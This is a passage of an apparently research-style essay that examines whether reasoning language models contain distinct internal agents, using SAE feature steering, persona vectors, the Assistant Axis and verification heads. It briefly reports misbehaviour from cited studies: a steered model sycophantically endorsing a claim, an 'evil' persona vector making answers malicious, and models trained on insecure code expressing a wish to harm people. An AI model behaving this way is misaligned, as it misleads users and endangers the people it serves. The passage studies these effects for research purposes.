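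Kim and colleagues used a structural equation model to estimate how steering affected accuracy. Increasing steering from 0 to +10 had a direct effect of 0.228 and an indirect effect of 0.066 through verification, setting subgoals and reasoning backwards. The direct effect covers everything else that steering changed, possibly including the number of combinations that the language model tried. The behaviours behind the indirect effect don't require a second agent, and the evidence for that effect is partly correlational because the researchers controlled the steering but not the number of verifications.

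#### What the random features rule out

To check whether steering any feature would have the same effect, the researchers steered 300 randomly chosen conversational features and 300 non-conversational ones. They steered each feature at twice its highest observed activation and tested it on 16 random problems. Conversational features raised accuracy by 4.17 percentage points more than the others (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 6.8). Feature 30939 did much better than either group.

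This control rules out that any disturbance at layer 15 would double accuracy. It is weaker evidence that conversation is the cause. The conversational features had to both activate near the start of a sentence and have an above-average conversation ratio, whereas the others only had to have a below-average ratio. Words at the start of a sentence often open a new step, so the gap of 4.17 points could come from where the features activate. Even if all of it comes from conversation, it is much smaller than the gain of 27.7 points from feature 30939. Most of that gain must come from something the typical conversational feature lacks.

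Steering can also change more than the researcher intends. *When Steering Shifts Discourse* (2026) examined side effects on qualities such as formality, repetition and depth of reasoning. In one example, a Qwen model's original response did not endorse the claim that AI would bring only benefits, and it gave reasons. The steered response simply agreed, and its reasoning-depth score from a judge model fell from 2 to 0. In the Countdown experiment, amplifying the feature may likewise have changed the trace's length, its opening and how readily the model gave up, as well as any expression of surprise.

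*Discovering a Shared Logical Subspace* (2026) produced the opposite change in style by steering Llama-3.1-8B on logical deduction problems, using a direction that reflects what natural-language and symbolic versions of the reasoning have in common. Traces that had been wrong became 9.83 steps shorter on average, and the model used fewer conversational fillers and more explicit links such as "since" and "so". In one case, the unsteered model got stuck in a loop of self-checks and answered wrongly, while the steered model reached the right answer in a short chain. So reasoning can improve without becoming more conversational. A conversational style may help in Countdown because the puzzle rewards repeated attempts, but it may hinder reasoning where each step should follow from the last.

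More searching does not always help. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* found that correct traces tend to be shorter than incorrect ones, and that accuracy peaks at an intermediate length. Part of this is probably because hard problems lead to both long traces and errors. Still, the search explanation only works if the unsteered model stopped searching too early, as it did in the published example.

#### Controls that would separate the explanations

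The most useful control would extend the unsteered model's trace to the length of the steered one by inserting "Let me try another combination" whenever the model was about to submit an answer. If accuracy rose to around 55%, conversation would add nothing to the search. If accuracy stayed well below that, the feature would have some effect beyond prolonging the attempt. Kim and colleagues adjust the counts of conversational behaviours for trace length, but they don't describe doing the same for accuracy.

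A second control would separate the effect of social language from the effect of trying again. The experimenter could steer a feature for "alternatively", which suggests another attempt without addressing anyone, and compare it with a feature for thanking or greeting someone. Both features would need to activate near the start of sentences and be about equally rare. If the search explanation is right, steering the "alternatively" feature should produce a large gain, and steering the other should produce little.

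The existing traces could also provide evidence without any new steering. A researcher could list every combination the model tries and calculate the success rate per combination. A productive debate should raise this rate by leading the model to choose better combinations, for instance because an objection rules out a whole family of them. A longer search would only increase the number of tries and leave the rate about the same.

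### Counting personality and expertise features

Kim and colleagues also used steering to look for diversity inside the network. They passed the layer-15 activations from each trace through the SAE and recorded which features were active. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored short descriptions of every feature, which another model had written, from 0 to 100 for their relevance to personality and to expertise. With 50 as the threshold, it labelled 5,455 features as personality-related and 15,436 as expertise-related.

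*Coverage* is the number of different features in a category that activate at least once in a trace. *Entropy* measures how evenly the activity is spread among them:

$$H_c = -\sum_{f \in c} p_f \log p_f,$$

where $p_f$ is feature $f$'s share of the category's activity, measured in tokens. If two features are each active on 50 tokens, the entropy is about 0.69. If one is active on 90 tokens and the other on 10, it is about 0.33. The paper prints the formula with raw token counts in place of shares, but its small differences in entropy only make sense with shares.

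At +10, compared with no steering and after adjustment for trace length, the results were:

| Category | Extra features (coverage) | Change in entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Personality-related | +316 | +0.262 |
| Expertise-related | +391 | +0.096 |

The researchers take this as a sign that steering brings in a wider range of personalities and expertise. But the two categories together contain up to 64% of the dictionary, so they are a poor way to detect characters. Almost any change that made the text more varied would activate more features in both.

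The labels are also unreliable. Kim and colleagues give three examples of personality-related features that became more active after steering. Two of them, 26139 and 14476, also appear in their list of expertise features, with the same activity figures but different descriptions. Feature 26139 is described as "phrases related to social interaction and community engagement" in the personality list and as "mathematical concepts related to integers and their properties" in the expertise list. Feature 14476 is linked to emotional themes in stories in one list and to quantities and units in the other. The mathematical descriptions are much more plausible when the text is a puzzle about integers.

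Thirteen of the 16 expertise features in the published list have mathematical descriptions. Two others are supposed to represent alternative medicine and automotive engineering, which have no obvious relevance to an arithmetic puzzle. Greater "expertise diversity" in these traces may therefore mean little more than a greater variety of calculations, which we would expect from a longer search.

The researchers steered the model and read its features at the same layer, layer 15, which is another problem with the measurement. If they took the readings while the added vector was still present, some features may have switched on only because they point in a similar direction to feature 30939. Running the finished text through the unsteered model would avoid this.

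Even with perfect labels, coverage and entropy could not show that the features belong to separate agents. If features A, B and C were active together during objections, and D, E and F during proposals, the pattern would look like two agents. Scattering the same activity at random across the trace would destroy that pattern but leave coverage at six and entropy unchanged. Evidence for agents would have to show that certain features appear together, disappear together and return as a group later in the trace. Even that would only be a first step, because some grouping of this kind is also possible on the shared-modes reading.

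### Whether SAE features track reasoning or wording

The dispute over feature 30939 is part of a wider one about whether SAEs identify features of reasoning. Many studies look for "reasoning features" by comparing activations on reasoning traces with activations on ordinary text. But reasoning traces also contain particular words, such as "wait" and "let", so a feature that only detects those words would pass the comparison. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the features found this way track reasoning or only such words.

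They begin with a mathematical reason to expect trouble. Suppose that an activation during reasoning is

$$h = a v_1 + b g,$$

where $v_1$ is a fixed direction for a recurring cue such as "wait", and $g$ varies across $k-1$ other directions with the content and phrasing of the reasoning. In this simplified version, the SAE pays a penalty $\lambda$ on the size of each entry it uses to reproduce $h$. The cue needs only one entry. The rest of the reasoning needs many small ones, and the penalty tends to set small entries to zero. Ma and colleagues prove that the expected energy (squared length) that survives from the varied part is at most

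$$b^2\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}.$$

This limit shrinks exponentially as the number of directions grows. An SAE can therefore keep the word but lose most of the reasoning that came with it, even if its dictionary contains all the right directions. The model is deliberately simple and is meant to motivate the experiments, not to describe how real SAEs train.

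For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, the researchers took the 100 features that best separated reasoning text from general web text. They then inserted a few of the words that most activate each feature into text without reasoning. Between 45% and 90% of the features became significantly more active. One of the models was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which Kim and colleagues also steered, though here the experiments used a different SAE and layer 19. In that model, 77 of the 100 features responded to inserted words when the reasoning text was mathematical, and 59 did when it covered general questions.

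Ma and colleagues then examined 248 features that had not responded in this way. A language model guessed what each feature detects and wrote two kinds of counterexample: non-reasoning text that strongly activates the feature, and paraphrases of reasoning that keep the meaning but barely activate it. The model found both kinds for every feature, and none of the 248 qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to stock openings such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

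This test is strict because the language model had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples, so a feature that tracks reasoning imperfectly would also fail. Ma and colleagues add that reasoning could be spread over many features, or that one feature could respond to both wording and some aspect of reasoning. Their results still undermine the practice of calling a single feature a reasoning feature because it is more active on reasoning text.

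In a small study, they also steered three features in another model, Gemma-3-12B, again at twice each feature's highest activation. None improved accuracy. On GPQA's science questions, accuracy fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% or 33.3%, depending on the feature. This differs sharply from the Countdown result, but it is not a failed replication because the model, features and tasks were also different.

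These experiments also don't contradict the finding on feature 30939, which Ma and colleagues did not test. Kim and colleagues chose that feature for its link to conversation and describe it as a discourse marker, which is a claim about wording. Amplifying a feature that only detects a word can still have a large effect. As Ma and colleagues explain, steering a "wait" feature can make a model write the word more often and so change what follows, even if the feature does not represent reflection or backtracking. This is very close to the search explanation of the Countdown result, and it means that a gain in accuracy is not enough to show that feature 30939 represents a change of perspective.

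The same tests would be easy to run on feature 30939. A researcher could insert "Oh!" into an encyclopedia article, then rewrite a surprised reply in a dialogue without any such word. If the feature responds only to the article, it detects the word rather than the social situation.

As of October 2026, no replication of the steering result appears to have been published. A replication could start with Neuronpedia's *deepseek-r1-distill-llama-8b* (2025), an entry in an online catalogue of SAE features, which lists another layer-15 dictionary of the same size for this model. The dictionary's label, "openr1", suggests that its training text included reasoning traces. If a surprise feature from that dictionary also doubled accuracy on Countdown, the result would no longer depend on a single hand-picked direction.

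## Persona directions measured during reasoning

*Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (Herrmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) defines eight personas in advance as directions in activation space, then measures how closely a reasoning model's activations align with each direction at every token of a trace. This method keeps the order of events, so it can show whether "verifier" activity comes and goes as the model works. Counts of personality-related SAE features can't show this because they reduce a whole trace to one number.

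### Computing a persona vector

A persona vector is the difference between a model's mean activations when it is prompted to show a trait and when it is prompted to suppress it. Chen and colleagues proposed this procedure in *Persona Vectors* (2025) and, according to Beckmann and Butlin, extracted seven vectors from two small chat models, including vectors for evil, sycophancy and humour.

To build the planner's vector, Herrmann and colleagues have a model answer questions under the instruction "Respond like a strategic planner" and again under "Do not plan or outline". They record the residual stream at layer $\ell$ for the tokens of each answer and subtract one mean from the other:

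$$v_\ell = \overline{a}_\ell(Y^+) - \overline{a}_\ell(Y^-).$$

Here $Y^+$ is the set of answers with planning and $Y^-$ is the set without. Whatever the two sets share cancels out. If one coordinate of the activations averages 5.0 in both sets, its entry in the vector is 0. If it averages 3.0 with planning and 1.0 without, its entry is 2.0.

The remainder contains the trait and anything that tends to accompany it. A "strategic planner" probably writes more numbered steps and more sentences that begin with "First", so the vector will partly represent those. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) adds a filter to the same basic method. A judge model scores each answer for altruism from 0 to 100, and a pair of answers counts only if the altruistic prompt produced a score of at least 50 and the opposite prompt a lower one. This excludes answers that don't show the trait, but it doesn't remove the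 wording that accompanies it.

According to Beckmann and Butlin, adding the "evil" persona vector to a model's activations makes its answers malicious, and subtracting it suppresses such answers. They suggest that persona vectors work like switches that determine which of its many learned behaviours the model uses. A "verifier" vector might work the same way, or it might only make the text sound more careful.

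### From Schoenfeld's episodes to eight personas

Herrmann and colleagues took their personas from Alan Schoenfeld, who studied hundreds of hours of recordings of people thinking aloud while solving mathematics problems. In 1985 he divided their work into episodes of reading, analysing, planning, implementing, exploring and verifying. A later version added monitoring, in which solvers track their progress or notice that they are confused.

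In *Understanding the Thinking Process of Reasoning Models*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had human annotators apply these labels to 3,087 sentences from DeepSeek-R1's solutions to school mathematics problems. Under this scheme, "But wait, hold on." counts as monitoring, and a sentence that double-checks a calculation counts as verifying.

Li, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models*, added an eighth episode for giving the answer. They had GPT-5 label 410,991 sentences that 15 models wrote on 100 harder problems. The table lists the episodes, the persona that Herrmann and colleagues made from each, and the share of tokens that two related models spent on it:

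| Episode | Persona | QwQ-32B (reasoning) | Qwen-2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Interpreter | 3.0% | 5.9% |
| Analyse | Analyst | 24.5% | 22.8% |
| Plan | Planner | 6.3% | 13.6% |
| Implement | Solver | 35.7% | 45.6% |
| Explore | Explorer | 14.0% | 0.9% |
| Verify | Verifier | 11.1% | 3.4% |
| Monitor | Monitor | 2.1% | 0.7% |
| Answer | Arbiter | 3.3% | 7.3% |

Reasoning models explore and verify far more than non-reasoning models do. They tend to go back and forth between the two, while non-reasoning models mostly move straight to implementation. Across a whole trace, analysis and planning decline, implementation peaks in the middle, and verification increases towards the end.

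These are differences in what the models do at different times. As with Bloom's categories, one person can do all of them in turn, so using the noun "verifier" for whatever verifies does not imply a second person. The boundaries between the categories are also blurred in the text. When Li, Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 as an annotator, its most common errors were labeling analysis and implementation as verification.

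### Tracking the personas token by token

For persona $k$ at token $t$, Herrmann and colleagues calculate an alignment score:

$$s_{k,t} = \frac{\langle v_k, a_t\rangle}{\lVert v_k\rVert}.$$

A persona's score is the dot product of its vector $v_k$ and the current activation $a_t$, divided by the length of $v_k$. This measures how far the activation extends in the persona's direction. If the activation is (3, 4) and the planner's vector points along the first axis, the planner's score is 3, however long the vector is.

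Each token therefore gets eight scores. Herrmann and colleagues call the resulting curves the *polylogue*. The persona with the highest score at a token is the dominant one, and the *switching rate* is the fraction of steps at which the dominant persona changes. For example, the sequence solver, solver, verifier, solver, solver has two changes in four steps, so its switching rate is 0.5.

A high switching rate can arise when two scores are nearly equal and small fluctuations keep reversing their order, so it does not necessarily indicate a lively exchange between personas. Herrmann and colleagues used the rate, along with other measurements, to predict correct answers, but it was not among the five strongest predictors for any of their four models.

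Averaged over many responses, the interpreter curve is highest at the start of a solution and the arbiter curve at the end, while the explorer and solver directions remain active through the middle.

### How distinct the eight directions are

Eight persona directions with different names can still overlap. Herrmann and colleagues measured the overlap in two ways. The first is a distance between each pair of vectors, $1 - |\cos(v_i, v_j)|$, which is 0 when they lie along the same line and 1 when perpendicular.

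The second is the *effective rank*, which estimates how many independent directions the whole set covers. They stack the eight vectors as the rows of a matrix and compute its singular values $\sigma_i$, which measure how much of the set lies along each of a series of perpendicular directions. The effective rank is then

$$r_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}, \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}.$$

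For example, the distance between the solver and the verifier, averaged across the models, is 0.25, which corresponds to a cosine of 0.75. Two vectors of length 1 with this cosine have squared singular values of 1.75 and 0.25. Their shares $p_i$ are 0.875 and 0.125, and the squares of those shares add up to about 0.78. The effective rank is therefore 1/0.78, or 1.28, compared with 2 for perpendicular vectors of equal length. Together, the two personas cover little more than one independent direction.

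The results for all eight personas were:

| Model | Effective rank (maximum 8) | Mean distance between pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B | 1.85 | 0.45 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 2.68 | 0.58 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 2.83 | 0.52 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 3.74 | 0.73 |

The persona vectors overlap much more than eight random directions of equal length would. In a space with thousands of dimensions, such random directions would be almost perpendicular, with an effective rank close to 8. Some pairs of persona vectors are fairly distinct, such as the interpreter and the planner at 0.82, but the solver and the verifier, the pair that matters most here, are among the closest.

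The distance ignores sign, so the solver and verifier vectors could be close because they point in similar directions or in nearly opposite ones. If the directions are similar, the two scores rise and fall together, and the method barely distinguishes calculating from checking. If they are nearly opposite, the model checks less when it solves more, and vice versa. Neither case looks like two independent agents, but the second would be a much clearer sign of separate modes.

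Of the four models, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct has the most distinct persona vectors, and it is the only one without reasoning training. If that training created separate agents, we might expect the reasoning models to have the more distinct vectors. But the comparison is weak because the vectors come from different depths. Qwen's come from layer 0, at the bottom of the network, where activations still largely reflect the current word.

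The low ranks may also come partly from the method. Herrmann and colleagues note that they built all the vectors from one prompt template, which could make them similar. A vector much longer than the others would also lower the effective rank, even if all eight were perpendicular, and the paper doesn't mention scaling them to equal length.

### Three tests of the persona scores

Herrmann and colleagues tested the persona scores on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from 14 subjects. They asked whether the scores match the text, whether they predict correct answers, and whether they can guide steering. The table gives the results of the first and third tests:

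| Model | Match with text: persona scores | Match with text: label frequency | Accuracy, unsteered | Accuracy, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 0.35 | 0.59 | 63.3% | 64.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 0.51 | 0.50 | 62.3% | 64.5% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 0.54 | 0.49 | 53.0% | 38.5% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B | 0.47 | 0.51 | 44.4% | 48.8% |

They measured the match with the text by having a judge model assign one persona to each paragraph. They then ranked the eight personas by their average scores in that paragraph, after correcting for scores that overlap or vary more than others. A paragraph earned 1 point if the judge's persona ranked first, 1/2 if it ranked second, 1/3 if it ranked third, and so on. A random ranking would average 0.34.

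The persona scores did better than random on all four models, though only by 0.01 on Qwen. A tougher baseline ranks the personas by how often the judge used them, in the same order for every paragraph. The persona scores beat it on two of four models, by 0.01 and 0.05. This baseline has the advantage of using the judge's label frequencies, but a good detector of verifying should still outperform a fixed ranking.

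In the second test, a statistical model predicted whether an answer was correct from the persona scores at different points in the response. Its predictions were better than chance, but not clearly better than predictions from eight random directions. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that the model's predictive accuracy cannot be attributed to what the personas mean.

The individual predictors are still suggestive. For the DeepSeek model, the strongest predictor of a wrong answer was a high monitor score at the final token. Herrmann and colleagues interpret this as the model still being unsure at the end, but their 3,072-token limit on sequences may be a simpler explanation. A trace that reached the limit would stop mid-reasoning and usually have no answer to mark as correct. Excluding unfinished traces would show how much of the effect remains.

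The third test applied rules based on the strongest predictors, such as "strengthen the interpreter in the first paragraph", to 504 new questions. Steering can change the course of a trace. In one example, amplifying the arbiter in the fourth paragraph made the DeepSeek model commit to a solution and stop.

Steering raised accuracy in three models, by 0.8, 2.2 and 4.4 percentage points (about 4, 11 and 22 questions), and lowered it in Phi-4-reasoning from 53.0% to 38.5%. With 504 questions, the margin of error on a single accuracy figure is roughly 4 points, and Herrmann and colleagues give no significance estimates. The drop is far too large to be noise. Phi-4-reasoning received the highest steering strength of the four, so the steering may have been too strong, although strengths are hard to compare between models with different activations.

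Even the improvements don't show that the right persona helped at the right time, because Herrmann and colleagues' only control was no steering. Steering with random directions would test whether the choice of persona matters, and shuffling the same persona vectors across paragraphs would test whether their timing does.

### Ordered phases without separate agents

The clearest result is the order of the phases, which appears in both the labelled text and the activations. But we would expect this order whether the network contains agents, modes or neither, because any competent solver reads the question first and gives the answer last. Herrmann and colleagues state that their term "polylogue" does not imply that a model contains discrete agents or voices.

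Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct writes almost no exploratory paragraphs, yet its explorer score, measured from its activations, stays high through the middle of its responses. Its "explorer" vector probably measures something other than exploration, because Qwen's persona scores match its text hardly better than random scores do. The model could instead be exploring without writing it down, but this is less likely.

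The smooth average curves are not evidence against sudden changes of speaker. If each trace switches abruptly but at a different point, such as 30% of the way through one and 60% through another, the average over many traces is a gradual slope. Individual traces, lined up at the start of each objection, would be more informative.

The persona vectors may also be too crude to detect structure that exists. When a model writes a reasoning trace before its answer, Herrmann and colleagues take the vectors only from the tokens after the trace. A model told to respond as a verifier may write a cautious final answer without using the process that catches errors mid-trace. They also chose the layer and steering strength using four personas (solver, "ethical", "creativity" and "agreeableness"), of which only the solver was among the final eight.

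Checking also might not produce a constant direction. It may consist of attention heads that compare a result with an earlier line, and their output would depend on the content of both. Averaging over many answers would remove most of this signal. The weak results are therefore evidence against using these eight vectors to detect separate personas, but much weaker evidence against the existence of a distinct checking process.

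### What a change of speaker looks like inside a model

Language models represent speakers, so we can test whether a model's objection to its own reasoning resembles a known change of speaker. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) mapped 275 roles in three models. For each role, they collected 1,200 answers, excluded those that didn't fit the role, and averaged the activations of the rest. Between 4 and 19 dimensions were enough to explain 70% of the variation among the roles.

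The most important dimension separates the default chat assistant from characters unlike it. Evaluators, reviewers and analysts are at the assistant's end, while bards, tricksters and ghosts are at the other. From this, Lu and colleagues derived the Assistant Axis, the difference between the model's average activations when it speaks as itself and when it fully plays other roles. Pushing a model away from the assistant's end made it more likely to invent a human name or life history.

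Requests for technical explanations, bounded tasks and editing kept the models near the assistant's end. Emotional conversations and demands that the models reflect on their own nature moved them away. A response's position depended strongly on the latest user message. No new user message arrives during a reasoning trace, and the task is usually bounded, so the known causes of a shift are mostly absent.

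*Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) used SAEs to compare speakers in three settings in Google's small model Gemma-3-4B-IT: the ordinary assistant, role-play, and stories with characters. The role-play personas were a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog called Poppy. Filtering out features that were rare, common to all settings or tied to a particular prompt wording left between 108 and 225 features at each of three layers.

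The role-play personas kept many of the assistant's features. At the middle layer, the assistant shared 44 of the selected features with role-play and only 7 with stories. Story characters largely lacked the features for the assistant's traits and identity. A feature that makes the model validate the user's emotions was active in at least 99.5% of samples for the assistant and for all four personas. The personas became more distinct at later layers, as features for tone and subject matter appeared.

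Danilov and colleagues also found two features that distinguish speaking in character from speaking as a detached assistant. One, number 133, stays active over continuous stretches of a character's speech. It was active in 4.3% of the assistant's samples and in at least 97.5% of those for the janitor, the robot and the dog. It was active in only 45% of samples for the teacher, whose style is closest to the assistant's, so the feature can miss a persona that resembles the assistant. When the researchers suppressed it, the model sounded like an assistant trying to portray a character.

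In a small experiment, Beckmann and Butlin compared the user's turns with the model's. They tracked Qwen 3 32B's position on the Assistant Axis through a conversation in which it gradually came to describe itself as conscious. In one version, they kept the model near the assistant end of the axis during its own replies. This preserved the helpful-assistant persona in the replies but hardly changed the readings on the user's words. They propose that the model uses the axis to represent the user during the user's turns and returns to its own persona when it replies.

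To find out how the persona returns, they edited the stored keys and values for the model's earlier replies. Before the edit, the model answered "who are you?" with "ghost in the machine" ten times out of ten. Afterwards it called itself a "language model" every time. Later replies therefore recovered the persona at least partly by attending to earlier ones. The experiment is preliminary and uses a single conversation, but it shows that a network can leave a persona and return to it without any private memory. A verifier could in principle return between passages of a trace by the same route. (Whether such a persona would count as a mind is a separate question.)

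### Whether an objection is a change of speaker

None of these studies tests the moment when a reasoning model objects to its own proposal. Lu and colleagues average their readings over whole responses, which would hide a brief change within a response. Danilov and colleagues used 50-token replies to emotional messages and requests for stories. The comparison therefore has to rely on predictions from these results.

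A critical verifier resembles the evaluators and reviewers at the assistant's end of the axis, so a model could write an objection without leaving its usual persona. A creative ideator might instead resemble a bard or a bohemian, in which case the reading on the axis should fall when the model proposes something and recover when it objects. But DeepSeek-R1's task of rewriting a sentence about hatred and fire is close to the editing requests that kept other models near the assistant's end, so I expect little movement there. A steady reading on this one axis would not rule out differences in other directions.

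It also matters whether a change affects the model's evaluations. Beckmann and Butlin describe work by Gilg and colleagues on a direction that tracks how much a model "likes" a task. For the ordinary assistant, the signal is strong for creative writing and weak for writing a phishing email. When the model adopts an evil persona, the signal becomes strong for phishing. A verifier with aims of its own should alter evaluations in a similar way. A lower evaluation after an objection would not be enough to show a separate verifier, because a single solver that noticed a mistake would also rate the proposal lower.

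*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers a broader theory of how models come to speak as particular characters. During pre-training, a model learns to predict text by simulating the people and characters who might have written it. Later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, and users mostly interact with this character. As evidence, the paper cites models that are trained to write insecure code and then express a wish to harm people, as though the training had changed the sort of character they simulate as the Assistant.

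The theory is compatible with several speakers in one text, since a model that can continue a story must track what each character knows and wants. It does not imply that a reasoning trace is such a story. Marks and colleagues are unsure whether models treat their reasoning as the Assistant's own thoughts or as a computation that helps them simulate the Assistant. If the reasoning is the Assistant's own thinking, an objection in it is most naturally read as the Assistant changing its mind.

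In one example from Marks and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked whether 3 + 5 = 8. It confirmed the sum in its reasoning, began its answer with "No", and then apologised and said that the sum was correct. Marks and colleagues suspect that the model expected the Assistant both to answer "No" to simple arithmetic questions of this kind and to be knowledgeable, and was trying to portray one character from these conflicting expectations. On this explanation, one badly portrayed character is enough to account for the exchange, though a judge looking for perspectives could easily find two speakers in it.

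They also describe a possibility closer to separate agents. Suppose a model can simulate Alice, whose knowledge extends to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. If the model is trained to deny knowledge of the 2024 Olympics, it might learn to switch from Alice to Bob whenever the subject comes up. Both characters would use the same weights and the same text, but Alice would have access to facts that Bob lacks. This hypothetical case shows how personas could differ in information without separate memories. A verifier of this kind would catch errors by using knowledge that the model does not use while it writes as the solver. The persona scores do not test for this, because they measure how the activations resemble a role, not which facts the model can use in that role.

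## Whether proposing and checking use different parts of the network

A persona score measures what a model's activations resemble, but not which components produced them. Checking could still depend on parts of the network that proposing does not use, and those parts would be the best candidates for a physical verifier. Researchers have looked for specialised experts, attention heads and neurons, and for separate directions in the residual stream.

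A component that is active during checking may not be necessary for it. To find out, a researcher has to disable the component and see whether checking fails. If checking fails but the model still proposes ideas as well as before, checking depends on a component that proposing doesn't require.

### Experts in DeepSeek-R1

In a mixture-of-experts model, an "expert" is a small block of the network, not a specialist with its own opinions. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) explains that such a model replaces the MLP in many of its layers with several blocks of the same general structure, and each token passes through only a few of them. This allows the model to be larger without needing much more computation per token. DeepSeek splits the blocks into smaller ones and uses more of them at once, which allows more combinations.

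*Assembly of Experts* (2025) gives the figures for the design that DeepSeek-R1 shares with DeepSeek-V3. The model has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for any one token. In each mixture-of-experts layer, a router picks 8 of 256 experts, while one shared expert processes every token. For the experts that the router picks, the layer computes

$$h_x = \sum_{i \in S} w_i \, E_i(x),$$

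where $S$ is the set of chosen experts, $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$ for token $x$, and the weights $w_i$ add up to 1. There are about 410 trillion ways to choose 8 experts from 256, and the router makes a new choice at every token and in every such layer.

A persona would have to last for many tokens, but DeepSeek-R1's router chooses experts again for each token. When the model writes "But that adds 'deep-seated' which wasn't in the original," each layer combines the outputs of its chosen experts into one update, so no single expert produces the objection. The experts also don't store information between tokens, because attention carries information along the text and the model does not divide attention among the experts.

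DeepSeek-V3 has as many experts as DeepSeek-R1, yet the judge model found only one perspective in its answer to the rewriting task. The number of experts therefore does not determine the number of perspectives, although reasoning training may have changed what the experts do.

In the newer model that *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes, the first few layers assign each token to experts using a fixed formula based on the token's ID number, rather than a learned router. In those layers, the token "But" goes to the same experts whether it begins an objection to a proof or a sentence about the weather.

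Later layers do use a learned router, so some experts could still specialise in checking. Earlier research found that the choice of experts depends mainly on the token itself, but a 2025 study of DeepSeek-R1 found that its experts specialise more by meaning.

### Two experts and the start of a trace

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Two Experts Are All You Need for Steering Thinking*, looked for experts in DeepSeek-R1 that go with reasoning. For each expert, they measured how much more often the router picks it at a particular token than it does elsewhere:

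$$\mathrm{nPMI}(x, E_i) = \frac{\log_2 \dfrac{p(E_i \mid x)}{p(E_i)}}{-\log_2 p(x, E_i)}.$$

The score is 0 if the token $x$ makes no difference and 1 if the expert and the token always occur together. Suppose the router picks an expert for one token in 32, which is the average rate, but picks it every time at the marker that opens the reasoning trace. The numerator is $\log_2 32 = 5$. The marker occurs once per trace, and traces in their mathematics experiment averaged 9,219 tokens, so the denominator is about 13.2 and the score is about 0.38.

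The final ranking adds an expert's score for the opening marker and subtracts its scores for the closing marker and for the word "Alternatively", which DeepSeek-R1 often writes when it proposes a new approach. The method therefore favours experts that are active when reasoning begins and less active when the model changes direction. It does not select for experts involved in checking. The opening marker is also a single token in a very predictable place, so a high score may reflect the token more than any kind of thinking.

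The two top-ranked experts for mathematics were number 182 in layer 39 and number 126 in layer 29. Wang and colleagues multiplied these experts' weights by 64 whenever the router picked them. Accuracy rose from 73.3% to 83.3% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, and from 63.3% to 73.3% on the 2025 AIME. Each set has 30 problems, so each gain amounts to three more correct answers.

The 2024 result is hard to interpret because Wang and colleagues used the same 30 problems to find the experts, choose the multiplier and measure the gain. The 2025 problems were new, but changing the prompt instead of the experts produced the same 73.3%. On science questions, changing the two experts made little difference. Accuracy fell from 91.9% to 89.5% in physics, rose from 49.5% to 50.4% in chemistry and stayed the same in biology.

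Wang and colleagues identified the two experts by correlation and then amplified them. They never disabled them, so their results can't show whether checking needs these experts or whether proposing would continue without them. If anything, amplifying them seems to make the model switch less. On the 2024 problems, an "underthinking" score, which is lower when reasoning is more efficient, fell from 12.0 to 10.2, and the traces became shorter. In the Countdown experiment on feature 30939, by contrast, perspective shifts increased along with accuracy. Wang and colleagues call their "cognitive expert" a hypothetical construct and offer no theory of why it should exist.

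### Attention heads that compare a result with the target

*The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model* (Lee, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives better evidence for a separate checking component. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on the Countdown puzzle. Training on one task made the model's traces very regular. The model tries one combination after another and ends each with a verdict, either "(this works)" or, if the target is 28, "(not 28)". This regularity let the researchers find the exact token at which the model checks an attempt.

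Researchers searched for the checking components from both ends of the network. Near the output, they looked for MLP neurons whose effect on the residual stream matches the difference between solved and unsolved attempts. Some of these neurons make words such as "correctly" or "success" more likely, and others do the same for words such as "failed". Switching off the "success" neurons made the model less confident, but it usually still gave the right verdict.

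In earlier layers, they looked for attention heads that put at least 10% of their attention on the target number when the model reaches a correct answer, and found 33 among the model's 576 heads. They then ranked these 33 by how strongly their outputs would activate the "success" neurons, and switched them off one at a time.

Lee and colleagues tested the model on 300 puzzles it had originally solved and confirmed. When they switched off three attention heads in layer 17, the model almost always labelled the correct solution as wrong and went on trying other combinations. Switching off three random heads had no comparable effect. Without the layer 17 heads, most of the "success" neurons also became almost inactive, which suggests that the heads bring in the target number and the neurons turn a match into a judgement that the solution is correct.

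The model kept proposing combinations after this intervention, but Lee and colleagues describe switching the heads off only when the model was about to write a verdict. The heads were working again while it wrote the next combination, so the experiment doesn't show that the model can propose combinations without them. To test that, researchers could leave the heads off throughout and compare the new combinations with the usual ones.

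The component is also much narrower than the word "verifier" suggests. It compares a result with a number in the prompt but doesn't check the arithmetic that produced the result. In one published trace, the model has to make 46 from 3, 87 and 38. It tries 87 − 38 − 3, which is correct, but miscalculates it as 113 and writes "(not 46)". The comparison worked, but the model rejected the right answer because of an arithmetic mistake that a critical verifier with expertise should have caught.

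Lee and colleagues conclude that the three heads are a critical part of a larger circuit for checking. Other ways of ranking the heads produced sets of 8 to 17 heads, and turning off any of these sets also disabled checking. Head 14 in layer 17 appears in all of these sets, but most of the other heads vary.

#### A second chance in a larger model

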